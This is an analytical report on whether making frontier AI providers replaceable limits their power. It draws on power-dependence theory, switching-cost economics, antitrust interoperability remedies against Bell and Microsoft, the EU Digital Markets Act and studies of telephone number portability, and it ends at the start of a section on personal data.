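# Replaceable AI providers: a check on concentrated power and its safety costs

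## What makes a provider replaceable, and what power that limits

A frontier provider is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable in the world and sells access to them. Only a few exist, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As businesses, governments and individuals arrange their work around these models, the providers gain power over them. One proposed check on that power is to make providers replaceable, so that customers could move to an adequate alternative at tolerable cost and in tolerable time. Governments can encourage this by making dominant firms open their interfaces or hand over customers' data, and developers can encourage it by publishing models that anyone may run. Publishing a model carries a serious risk, because people who want to do harm can download it too, and nobody can take it back. Whether replaceability is worth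 that risk depends first on which kinds of power it restrains.

### How a model reaches its users

A language model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, adjusted during training. They determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has licensed. Customers use it over the internet, either on a website such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer of a closed model controls who has access to it and prohibits, mediates or oversees any changes to how it works.

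Some closed models also reach users through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and runs the model under licence on its own machines. For years, software developers had to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for most of OpenAI's services. OpenAI and Microsoft revised that arrangement in April 2026, and a day later Amazon began to offer OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its model rental service, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Customers can now change host and keep the model, which has some value, but they still have only one developer to deal with, and that developer's conditions can still apply on the new host. *Data retention*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that some developers require Amazon to carry out human review as a condition of access to their models.

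An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Even a single host can treat open and closed models differently. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days unless an eligible customer obtains an exemption. The rule does not apply to the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published.

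Open-weight models are often less open than the phrase "open source" suggests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that developers who release weights often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Developers may also attach licences that restrict commercial use or distribution, which is why CSET does not count Meta's Llama 2 as open source. The missing training data matters little to a customer who only wants to leave a supplier, because the weights are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (train it further on the customer's own data). Hardware is a larger obstacle, and so is the customer's dependence on others to publish newer models, since a downloaded copy does not improve by itself.

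### Dependence, exit and voice

Sociology has a precise version of the idea that alternatives limit power. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to the relation between two parties, not to a person or group alone. X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so calling X powerful is meaningless unless one says over whom. Emerson defined the power of B over A as equal to A's dependence on B. That dependence increases with how much A wants something that B can help A get, and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere.

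This definition includes the difficulty of reaching an alternative, so a rival product that would take two years to adopt reduces dependence very little. A provider may have a great deal of power without ever having made an unwelcome demand, because power is a potential that becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party would rather refuse. Power that comes from one kind of dependence can also be used to make demands of another kind. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect lets that person draw them into crime. Similarly, a supplier could use its customers' need for its software to dictate which other firms they can deal with.

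A provider and its customers depend on each other, and dominance comes from the difference in how much each side depends on the other. A provider with millions of small subscribers hardly depends on any one of them. Emerson derived four ways in which the weaker party can narrow this difference: it can want what the stronger party provides less, find other sources, give the stronger party a reason to value the relation more, or combine with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Finding other sources is illustrated by a town where all the builders depend on a single lender for capital. The builders readily welcome new lenders, and each one that arrives weakens the first lender's power over them. Emerson distinguished these four ways from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values or habits so that obeying hurts less. For example,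 a company that redesigns its product to suit a supplier's new conditions no longer feels the discomfort, but it is just as exposed to the supplier's next demand.

Eight years later, the economist Albert Hirschman examined how customers respond when a firm gets worse in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He distinguished leaving, which he called exit, from staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit costs the firm revenue. The firm can learn what is wrong from complaints, but complaining takes time and effort, and most dissatisfied customers will not bother where good rivals exist.

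Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, because they are also the people who would have complained most effectively. His example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers with most at stake switched to road transport and the treasury covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt no pressure from lost revenue or from complaints. Exit can also fail in a competitive market. If all the firms share a fault, unhappy customers move from one to another, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and no firm has a reason to change.

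Hirschman also saw that easy exit does not always weaken voice, because a firm listens more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave. The effect depends largely on who can leave. If large companies can afford to change AI provider and small ones cannot, the small customers could lose their most influential allies. If everyone can leave, but with some trouble, most will have a reason to complain first and a threat to back the complaint.

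### The limit on price

Emerson left dependence to be measured case by case. For a paying customer, a short calculation is enough to measure it.

Suppose that a year of service is worth V to the customer when it comes from the present provider and W when it comes from the best rival. The present provider charges p, the rival charges q, and the move would cost s. Staying leaves the customer with V − p. Moving leaves W − q − s. The customer stays as long as V − p is at least W − q − s, which rearranges to

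p ≤ q + (V − W) + s

or, in words, price ≤ rival's price + quality difference + switching cost. The right-hand side is a ceiling on what the provider can charge before the customer goes. With no rival at all, the only ceiling is V, the whole worth of the service.

The switching cost s covers everything a customer loses by changing providers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments that a buyer has made in one seller and would have to repeat for another, such as learning a software package or setting up a bank account. According to the lecture slides *Recognizing Lock-In*, the cost of abandoning durable equipment falls as the equipment ages, while the cost of abandoning accumulated data and trained staff rises the longer a customer stays.

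Suppose the current service is worth 100 to the customer and the rival's is worth 90, in any currency. The rival charges 20, and switching costs 15. The ceiling on the current provider's price is then 20 + 10 + 15 = 45, more than twice the rival's price for a service that is only a little better. The table shows how the ceiling changes when moving the customer's data costs less, when the rival improves, and when both happen.

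| Situation | Rival's price | Quality difference | Switching cost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Portability cuts the switching cost to 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Rival's service improves from 90 to 97 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 38 |
| Both changes | 20 | 3 | 5 | 28 |

Rules on interfaces and portability mainly affect the switching cost. Where a product is valuable because many other people use it, a rule that lets rivals connect to those people also makes the rival's product worth more, which narrows the quality difference. Open alternatives affect both the quality difference and the rival's price. A better open-weight model narrows the quality difference, and because any company with the hardware can host it, competition among hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running it. If the rival's price in the example fell from 20 to 12, the original ceiling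 of 45 would fall to 37. If instead the present provider's service improved until it was worth 120, the ceiling would rise to 65 with no change in the switching cost. This is why the argument depends so much on the open–closed gap, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Economists have long studied switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest model, with two identical firms and two periods. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer charges just under its rival's cost plus the switching cost. Both firms anticipate this profit and compete for the customer in the first period, which pushes the opening price below cost by exactly the switching cost. The customer pays no more over the two periods than if switching had been free.

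A real objection to worrying about lock-in is that competition can make it almost harmless, as a model in Shapiro and Varian's *Switching Costs* (1998) shows. The model assumes many identical internet providers, each with a monthly cost c, a customer whose cost of switching is s, and a monthly interest rate r. Competition then leads providers to offer a first-month discount of s and charge a regular monthly price of c + s × r/(1 + r). If the service costs 20 a month to supply, switching costs 15 and interest is 1 per cent a month, the customer gets 15 off the first bill and then pays about 20.15 a month.

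That result depends heavily on its assumptions, and a handful of frontier providers with different models doesn't fit the assumption of many identical firms. Farrell and Klemperer add that firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and that a very low opening price attracts people who take the bargain and never buy again. In most of the richer models they review, switching costs raise profits because each firm concentrates on its existing customers and leaves its rivals' customers alone. Klemperer found little of the evidence from actual markets convincing, though the few laboratory experiments pointed towards higher profits. The ceiling is therefore best read as the most that a provider could extract from an existing customer, regardless of how much of that the customer had already received as a discount.

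### Three kinds of power

Farrell and Klemperer observe that a firm can exploit locked-in buyers through poor quality just as well as through high prices, and the same reasoning applies to restrictive conditions of use. If the ceiling is 45 and the price is 30, the provider can impose conditions that the customer would pay up to 15 to avoid and still keep the business. Power over terms is this ability to raise prices or impose conditions on customers who cannot easily leave. Replaceability limits it directly, because anything that lowers the ceiling reduces how much the provider can demand.

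Power to cut off is the ability of a provider, or of a government acting through it, to withdraw a service on which others depend. In the same example, at a price of 30, the customer gains 70 from staying and would gain 55 from the rival after paying to move, so a withdrawal costs it 15, compared with 70 if there were no rival. But a customer who is cut off, unlike one who leaves by choice, cannot keep the old service running while it tests the new one. If the interruption itself does damage worth 40, the loss rises from 15 to 55. Time therefore matters far more here than in a dispute over price. The rival's independence and spare capacity also matter, because a rival under the same government offers no protection from that government's order, and one without spare capacity cannot take in everyone at once.

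Owning a copy of a model protects a customer differently from having a rival provider to switch to. A customer that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines does not need the developer's consent to keep using them. The developer can refuse to supply the next version but cannot switch off the current one. A customer that runs the weights on a rented cloud does not need the developer's continued consent either, but it still depends on the cloud host. If that host fails it, the customer can move the weights to another.

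Power from superior capability is what an actor can do to others because it has AI they cannot match. It might break into their computer systems, outmanoeuvre them in markets or, in the extreme case, help a small group seize a government. The victims need not be customers. A company could keep its best model for its own use and sell nothing, so it would have no subscribers to lose.

One could try to stretch Emerson's theory to cover this case. He thought dependence covered most, if not all, of the forms of power listed by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, which include coercion. In his terms, people under threat depend on the attacker for their safety. This is coherent, but it changes what counts as an alternative. The alternative would be a defence of their own or a protector, and switching to a competing provider would give them neither. Widely available models might still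 narrow the gap in capability by giving defenders tools closer to the attacker's. Emerson's account of alternatives, Hirschman's account of exit and the price ceiling can't be used to judge how well that would work.

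## Rules that force a dominant firm to open its interfaces

An interface is the point where one product exchanges signals or data with another, such as a telephone socket or the messages that let an office computer use a printer on the same network. A dominant firm can make rival products less useful to its own customers by keeping its interfaces secret or refusing to let those products connect. Courts and regulators have several times ordered such firms to allow interoperability, which means letting rival products work with the firm's system through its interfaces. If the order works, it reduces how much the firm can charge its existing customers.

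Several steps have to succeed for the order to have that result. The court or regulator has to pick the right thing for the firm to share. The firm has to describe it accurately enough for outsiders to build on, and offer it at a price and on conditions they can accept. Rivals then have to invest in products, and customers have to find and choose them. Meanwhile, the dominant firm can respond, for instance by closing another route that rivals need. A failure at any of these steps can leave customers as dependent as they were before.

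### Bell: free patents, closed network

In the 1950s most Americans got their telephone service from the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from another Bell company, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing firms and make AT&T buy its telephones by competitive bidding. The Department of Defense, which considered Bell vital to national defence, lobbied hard against this, and in 1956 the case ended in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Bell stayed whole, but it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

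Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether free access to a dominant firm's patents leads others to invent more. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so citations by other companies give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to exactly matched patents that had other owners and were not covered by the decree, so that they would not mistake a general boom in electronics for an effect of the decree.

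In an earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated that follow-on citations rose by 17 per cent over the first five years, or about 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing an independent American semiconductor industry to start.

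Almost none of this happened in telecommunications, the industry that the government had sued over. About 58 per cent of Bell's patents had their main use in other fields, where Bell sold nothing and its patents were the only obstacle to inventors. In telecommunications, a rival could now copy Bell's technology lawfully but had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell's operating companies were the main buyers of equipment and refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. The order, the specification and the price were all satisfactory, but the decree opened Bell's patents when rivals in telecommunications needed access to its network.

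In its Carterfone decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, struck down AT&T's ban on customers attaching equipment that AT&T had not supplied. The Carterfone was a device that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from the telephone company before they wired in anyone else's equipment, so using a rival's telephone carried an extra cost that using one from AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric did not. In the second half of the 1970s, the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards. Any manufacturer whose product met them could sell it to the public, and customers could plug it into a standard socket.

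Independent makers of telephones, answering machines and modems entered the market. The rule's effect on prices is harder to isolate, because electronic components were getting cheaper anyway and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 changed the industry again. Carterfone has no matched comparison like the one for the patents. The rule also had limited reach, since a household could choose its telephone but still had to plug it into the same company's network.

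### Microsoft: years of documentation, few rivals

Microsoft's power in the 1990s came from the programs that other firms wrote for Windows, about 70,000 of which ran only on Windows. These programs kept users on Windows, which gave developers a reason to keep writing for it. US courts held that Microsoft had illegally protected this position by obstructing Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java, which might one day have let developers write programs that ran on any computer. An appeal court threw out an order to break up the company, and milder judgments took effect in November 2002.

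One duty in those judgments concerned office networks, in which personal computers rely on servers, the central machines that store files, run printers and check passwords. Microsoft had to license to other firms the protocols (rules for the format and order of messages) that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's own servers. The judge hoped that programs running on rival servers would eventually make it matter less which operating system a personal computer ran, as Netscape's browser might have done.

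The first difficulty was writing the specification. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, describe how ten of Microsoft's technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages of documentation by August 2002. A year later only four companies had taken a licence. A committee of software experts, working for the government at Microsoft's expense, then tried to write small programs from the documentation. By February 2006 it had reported over 1,000 problems, of which Microsoft had resolved 300. That spring Microsoft decided to rewrite large parts of the documentation. By June 2007 about 350 of its employees were working on this and on a similar European programme, and it was still finding protocols that it should have disclosed at the start.

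Microsoft improved the licence terms over time. It suspended royalties, gave licensees access to the Windows source code and provided each with 500 hours of technical support. Even so, by mid-2007 only 29 companies had taken the licences that normally carried a royalty, and 13 had shipped a product. The California Group (2007) surveyed the licensees. The group consisted of six states and the District of Columbia, which had refused to settle and had pressed for tougher measures. Nine of the 13 companies with products described them as complements to Microsoft's servers, so if anything they made Windows servers more useful.

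The duty was due to end in November 2007, but the parties had already agreed to extend it by at least two years. In January 2008 the judge extended nearly all the other provisions as well, citing "extreme and unforeseen delay" (Page and Childers 2009, *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*). A later agreement extended the protocol duty to at least May 2011. Page and Childers blame the standard the judge applied. She wanted documentation that raised no technical issues at all in testing, whereas a software company would normally release a developer's manual once its customers could work with it and then correct the mistakes they reported. Microsoft said it knew of no licensee who had been unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documentation.

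### Did the remedy fail, or come too late?

According to the California Group, the share of new servers shipped with Windows rose from 55 to 72 per cent between 2002 and 2006. One would not expect such a rise if the licences had produced strong competitors. But it does not prove that the remedy had no effect, since Microsoft might have gained even more without it, or gained because its servers were good.

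Page and Childers think the remedy was mistaken from the beginning. When the government asked companies why they had turned down the licence, some objected to the royalty or the legal restrictions, but others said they did not need Microsoft's protocols because they could use industry-standard ones or install a small program of their own on each Windows computer. A firm that hoped to replace Windows also had good reason not to build its product on technology licensed from Microsoft. Page and Childers concluded that most developers had no use for the licence "in any form and at any price". They add that the remedy targeted Microsoft's handling of these protocols, which nobody had shown to be illegal.

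The California Group put more weight on the terms and the timing. Royalties and other conditions excluded developers of open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Those developers were Microsoft's main remaining competitors in servers. The group also quoted the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote that by the time each round of litigation had produced a cure, "the victim was already dead". No new product since the 1990s had threatened Windows as Netscape and Java once had, so the judgments had no such competitor to protect.

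Events in Europe provide a partial test of these explanations. In 1998 Sun asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its servers work fully with Active Directory, Microsoft's new system for managing users and passwords across a network. Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union (EU), ruled the refusal an abuse of dominance and ordered Microsoft to disclose complete and accurate specifications to rival server makers. The European order aimed to protect competition between servers, while the American judgments were meant to protect a possible future threat to Windows on desktop computers.

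Microsoft appealed, arguing in part that no specification could do what the Commission wanted. Servers that manage passwords across a large company constantly update one another, and each has to predict what the others will do if one of them fails. Microsoft argued that this was possible only if all the servers followed the same internal logic, and that the order would therefore in effect force it to let rivals clone its product. Andrew Tridgell, the founder of Samba, a free program that lets other servers do the work of Windows servers, replied that these protocols differed from Microsoft's others only in being secret. The court sided with the Commission in September 2007.

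Even then, the licensing terms nearly made the order ineffective. Page and Childers (2008) report in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision* that the Commission settled with Microsoft in October 2007 on a one-time fee of €10,000 for the information and an ongoing royalty for the patents. Samba could not accept the royalty, because its licence requires that everyone be able to pass the software on freely. A second round of talks produced an agreement in December. A non-profit foundation paid the €10,000, and Samba took no patent licence. Instead, Microsoft listed the patents it believed applied, so that Samba's engineers could design around them, and promised not to sue over any it left off the list.

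Samba's decision to take this licence counts against the strongest claim in Page and Childers' earlier article, because it shows that at least one important rival wanted the information once it came in a form it could use. The American licence had been useless to Samba because it carried royalties and left out the protocols that servers use with each other. Low demand for that licence was therefore poor evidence of low demand for interoperability. Page and Childers themselves expected the Samba agreement to matter more than anything the American programme had achieved.

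The specifications still came very late. Sun had asked for them when Active Directory was new, and Samba got them nine years later, when most large customers had already organised their networks around it. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, had said in 2005 that more than 85 per cent of large enterprises were using it. The California Group's data on server shares end in 2006, before the licence, so they cannot show the effect of the European remedy.

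Samba's gain may also have discouraged Microsoft from innovating, since a firm that expects to share its best work with free competitors may do less of it. A Microsoft lawyer complained to Page and Childers that Samba wanted to give away everything Microsoft sold. The Bell study is only slightly reassuring. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but the fall was smaller than the increase among other companies. However, regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return on its investment, which probably made the decree less damaging to Bell, and Microsoft had no such protection.

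### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has since tried to avoid such delays by writing the duties into law in advance. Its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that the Commission designates. By April 2026 there were seven, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, with 23 services between them. The main duties took effect in March 2024 and apply without proof that a company has abused its position.

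The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) calls the Act "fit for purpose" and proposes no amendments. The Commission enforces the Act, so it was assessing its own work. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) is more useful because it reports who has used the new rights.

| What the Act opened | Take-up by spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Messaging through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger | Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025 |
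| App stores on iPhones and iPads | At least five outside stores, with little public data on users |
| Choice screens for browsers and search engines | Firefox's daily users on Apple's iOS doubled in Germany and France; the browser Aloha reported a 250% surge in new users |
| Users' own data held by gatekeepers | About 40 outside firms connected, and thousands of users |
| Google's data on searches and clicks | No meaningful uptake |
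| Features of phones and computers | Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025 and reported solutions for 22; Alphabet received 57 public requests and released none in response; Microsoft released seven solutions |

Choice screens have produced the clearest gains and require the least work from rivals. Firefox and Aloha already had working browsers and needed only to be shown to users at the right moment. But most of the growth figures come from the browser companies, and a large percentage increase from a small base may hardly affect the market leader.

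In messaging, Meta has published the technical details and conditions that the Act requires, first for messages between two people and since September 2025 for group chats. Voice and video calls are due in September 2027. Several established messaging services have expressed interest, but none has connected. The Commission takes the launches by two start-ups as confirmation of demand. That seems generous, since two start-ups offering a service is weak evidence of how many people want to use it. People can already install another messaging app for free and keep WhatsApp for everyone else, so connecting the apps may save most users only a little trouble. The Commission has decided for now not to extend the duty to social networks, partly because an outside study found limited demand and greater technical difficulty there.

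The requirement that Google share its search data failed because of the terms Google offered. Rival search engines were interested, but they told the Commission that the data covered too little and that Google's method of anonymizing it removed much of its value. They also wanted fairer conditions, including on price. In January 2026, nearly two years after the duty began, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must supply. It opened a parallel case on giving outside AI services access to features of Android, Google's phone software.

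Apple's response has made it difficult to open up app stores. Before the Act, iPhone users could download apps only from Apple's store. Apple now allows other stores, but it set fees and eligibility rules for developers and made users go through a series of screens to install a rival store. The developer Epic Games reported that 65 per cent of people who began installing its store gave up. After Apple simplified the process in July 2025, that figure fell to 25 per cent. The completion rate therefore more than doubled, from 35 to 75 per cent, with no change in the rival's product. The Commission had told Apple in April 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the law on this point, and the case was still open a year later.

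Smaller companies and consumer groups mostly complain that enforcement is too slow and that gatekeepers comply on paper while discouraging use. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. Two had ended in fines, on Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple changed its design, and four were unfinished. Gatekeepers and their allies answer that interoperability is expensive, weakens security and privacy, and holds back innovation, and that regulators overestimate the demand for it. The messaging figures offer some support for the claim about demand, but the search figures do not, because interested firms were put off by what Google was offering.

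Some of the Act's other rules have also upset businesses it was supposed to help. Google changed its results page to treat competing comparison and booking sites more fairly, and small hotels reported that their web traffic or direct sales fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Their trade associations say the hotels now depend more on booking platforms, some of which also belong to gatekeepers; a hotel gains little from Google's weaker hold on customers if another large company takes Google's place.

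### What separates the successes from the failures

Bell's patents come closest to a controlled experiment, because Bell gave up the same patent rights in every field at once. Other inventors responded only where Bell did not also control the buyers. An order to share technology will therefore do little if the dominant firm can still refuse the connection or make installation unpleasant. Such an order will probably also have to be revised. The FCC had to revisit telephone equipment after AT&T found a new way to burden its rivals, and the European Commission has had to revisit Apple's installation screens. A regulator that can change its rules is better placed to make such revisions than a court that has to wait for the parties to come back.

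An interface is easier to keep open when rivals need little continuing help from the dominant firm. A telephone socket stays the same for decades, and a manufacturer can test a telephone by plugging it in. Microsoft, by contrast, had to document well over a hundred protocols, and its next server product added about ten more. When an interface changes with every version of a product, the firm has to keep updating the documentation, and someone has to keep checking it.

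The rival's own position matters at least as much. Samba had working software, many users and engineers who had spent years working out Microsoft's protocols from network traffic, and IBM, Apple and Sun had built products on it. Information alone was enough to help such a rival, provided that the terms suited the way it worked. Most of the American licensees had no comparable product, and better documentation did not give them one. A regulator has a much better chance of success if it can name the firms likely to use an interface and asks them beforehand what they need.

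Delay weakens these rules because customers keep investing in the dominant product during litigation. Their effect also depends on whether the open interface lets customers replace the dominant product itself or only something used alongside it. Carterfone let customers replace their telephones but not the network. The Samba licence made it easier to replace a Windows server, but a company that did so could keep Windows on all its desktop computers. According to the California Group, Windows had 93 per cent of its main market in 1991 and 92 per cent in 2006.

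## Rules that let customers keep their numbers and data when they leave

Open interfaces mostly help customers who want to use a rival's product alongside the dominant firm's. Customers who want to leave altogether need to take with them what they have built up at the old provider, such as a telephone number, a payment record or stored files, and portability rules let them do this. *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* (Giovannetti and Siciliani, 2020) traces the idea to telecoms regulators, who wanted people to be able to change operator without giving a new number to all their contacts and their bank. Governments have since applied it to personal data, bank accounts and cloud computing. The evidence on telephone numbers is by far the best, and portability has also worked better there.

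### Why cheaper switching can raise prices

A lower switching cost always reduces the most that a firm can charge an existing customer. But customers may not pay less on average. A customer who can easily leave is worth less to a firm, so firms may offer smaller discounts to new customers.

The conflict is sharpest when a firm must charge everyone the same price. Klemperer describes that price as a compromise between a high price that exploits existing customers and a low one that attracts new customers. A firm with many existing customers leans towards the high price, which he calls the "fat-cat" effect. This makes it easier for a new firm to enter the market and undercut the established one, at least among people who have not yet chosen a provider.

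Suppose a firm has 900 locked-in customers, each of whom costs 20 to serve and pays 30. It could win 100 new customers by cutting its price to 25. The cut would reduce this year's profit from existing customers by 4,500. Each new customer would bring in a profit of 5 this year and, because of lock-in, another 50 later. Together they would be worth 5,500, so the firm cuts its price. If portability reduces the later profit to 25 each, the new customers are worth only 3,000, and the firm keeps its price at 30. But portability also makes it easier for the original 900 to leave, and each departure costs the firm 10 this year and 25 later. If a price of 30 would drive away 43 or more customers who would have stayed at 25, the firm earns more by cutting its price.

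Which effect is larger depends on the market. *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) presents a model in which small switching costs lower the average price and large ones raise it. More generally, the paper finds that switching costs make a competitive market more competitive and an uncompetitive one less so. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (Fabra and García, 2012) similarly concludes that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets. Portability should therefore lower prices most where one firm is far ahead, but theory alone cannot establish whether it will lower them in a particular industry.

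### What happened to prices

American toll-free numbers provide the clearest test. A business with a toll-free number pays for the calls it receives and often prints the number on its catalogues and stationery. Until 1993, the three digits after 800 determined which long-distance company carried the call, so a business that changed carrier lost its number. On 1 May 1993, a new switching system that the FCC had required made every toll-free number portable.

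In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard studied 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Most bundled toll-free calls with ordinary long-distance calls, but some had no toll-free service. Those contracts served as a control group, because businesses had always been able to change their ordinary long-distance carrier and keep their numbers. The rules required carriers to charge old and new customers the same price, so the contracts reflected the net effect of the two opposing incentives.

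Call prices fell by 4.4 per cent on average after portability, with no significant change in the control group. Since toll-free calls made up only 31 per cent of the average contract, Viard calculated that their price had fallen by about 14 per cent. Prices for toll-free services sold separately fell by about as much, both at AT&T and at its main rival, MCI. AT&T's average contract brought in $1.37 million a month, including fixed fees, and Viard estimated that portability reduced this by about $95,000, or 6.9 per cent. Most of the revenue went on costs, so the profit margin fell by more, 22 per cent. The margin estimate is rougher than the one for call prices because Viard had to approximate some of the costs.

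Toll-free prices fell even though the market was growing very quickly, which makes the result more persuasive. Theory gives the best reason to fear that portability will raise prices in a growing market, because firms competing for many new customers have the most to gain from discounts. Some of the fall came before May 1993, after the decision to introduce portability but before it took effect, as one would expect if businesses were already taking their future freedom to switch into account.

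American mobile customers gained the same right in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that prices fell by 0.97 per cent for plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84 per cent for medium plans and 6.81 per cent for the largest. The lightest users saved 19 cents a month and the heaviest saved $10.29. An earlier version of Park's paper suggests that carriers had been charging more to groups with high switching costs. Viard found a similar pattern in toll-free services, where the price of the largest contract fell by 12 per cent more than that of the smallest. A rule that protects customers on average may therefore do very little for small ones.

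In *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025) found that American mobile prices fell by an average of 5.4 per cent, but by only 2.1 per cent if they left out the first two months and the last month of their data. Every American city introduced portability at the same time, so they could not compare cities with and without it. This makes other causes of falling prices harder to rule out than in the toll-free study.

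European countries introduced mobile number portability at different times, which gives researchers more to compare. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) uses quarterly data on 47 operators in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. It estimates that portability reduced prices by at least 4.15 per cent and left consumers better off by at least €2.15 per person per quarter. A 2012 reform in Chile let mobile users keep their numbers and freed them from contract restrictions on leaving. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* reports that average prices there fell by 7.2 per cent.

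The right to keep a phone number is of little use to someone who needs their phone every day if the transfer takes nearly a month. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries and found that prices fell significantly only where regulators required operators to move a number within five days. The fall took about a year to appear. An earlier version of the study found no significant change in switching in countries with slower transfers. When the UK introduced mobile portability, moving a number took 25 days on average, and only 12 per cent of the residential customers who changed operator in the first two years kept their number. After the average wait fell to five days, the share rose to 18 per cent among households and from about half to 80 per cent among businesses.

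Not every study finds that portability lowers prices. Lyons describes research on South Korea in which portability reduced average switching costs by more than 35 per cent, but prices continued on their earlier path. *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022) compared 563 mobile operators in 178 countries between 2000 and 2017, and estimated that portability raised average revenue per user by 16 per cent and operators' profits by $47 million a quarter.

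They explain this with what they call a conversion funnel. Operators sold cheap prepaid service to attract customers they hoped to lock in and later move to expensive monthly contracts. Once customers could take their numbers elsewhere, operators could no longer count on that later profit, so they had less reason to keep prepaid service cheap. Revenue per prepaid user rose, while revenue per contract user hardly changed. The same reasoning could apply to any service with a cheap or free basic version and an expensive advanced one, including chatbots.

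Revenue per user can rise even when prices fall, however, because people may make more calls or choose larger plans. Abolfathi and colleagues also found that more customers moved to monthly contracts. Their result is therefore compatible with the lower price per minute that Lyons measured. The rise in profits is harder to reconcile with the view that portability weakens operators, but an operator can lose some of its hold on each customer and still earn more overall. On balance, the studies that measure prices most directly support a modest reduction, usually of a few per cent and larger for toll-free calls.

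### Cheaper service from the same large firms

A lower price limits one use of a dominant firm's power, but the firm may still be dominant. Hong Kong introduced mobile number portability in 1999, and *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) found that it pushed prices down but may have helped the larger networks grow. Operators charged less for calls within their own network than for calls to another, so customers of a large network could call more people at the lower rate. Once customers could keep their numbers, more of them were free to switch to a larger network for that benefit.

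Wei (2013), in *Reducing Consumer Switching Costs with Technology Portability*, examined 218 operators in 52 countries and found that small firms gained market share from large ones. But the large firms kept the more valuable contract customers and charged higher average prices, while the small firms mainly attracted pay-as-you-go customers. A regulator that looked only at subscriber numbers would have overestimated how much the large firms had lost.

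Researchers also disagree about how leading firms set prices in response. A preliminary study by Keller, Miller and Wei (2010), *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs*, found that market leaders across 52 countries cut prices less than their rivals did. Chen and colleagues found that larger American carriers cut prices more than smaller ones did. The difference may arise because a leader with many loyal customers loses a lot of revenue by cutting its price for all of them, while a leader whose customers are ready to leave has to cut its price to keep them.

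In the American data, quality seems to have decided which carriers gained. Verizon had the best ratings for call quality and AT&T's mobile business had the worst, and both cut prices by nearly 6 per cent. Averaged across cities, AT&T then lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, more than a fifth of its share, while Verizon gained 1.3 points. Of the 25 cities surveyed, Verizon was the largest carrier in 14 in 2003 and 17 in 2004. Portability left customers better off, but it strengthened an already strong carrier instead of spreading power among more firms.

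AT&T's share of the toll-free market fell further, from 80 per cent in early 1990 to 67 per cent in late 1994. More than three years of that period came before portability, so the rule cannot explain all of the decline.

### Personal data

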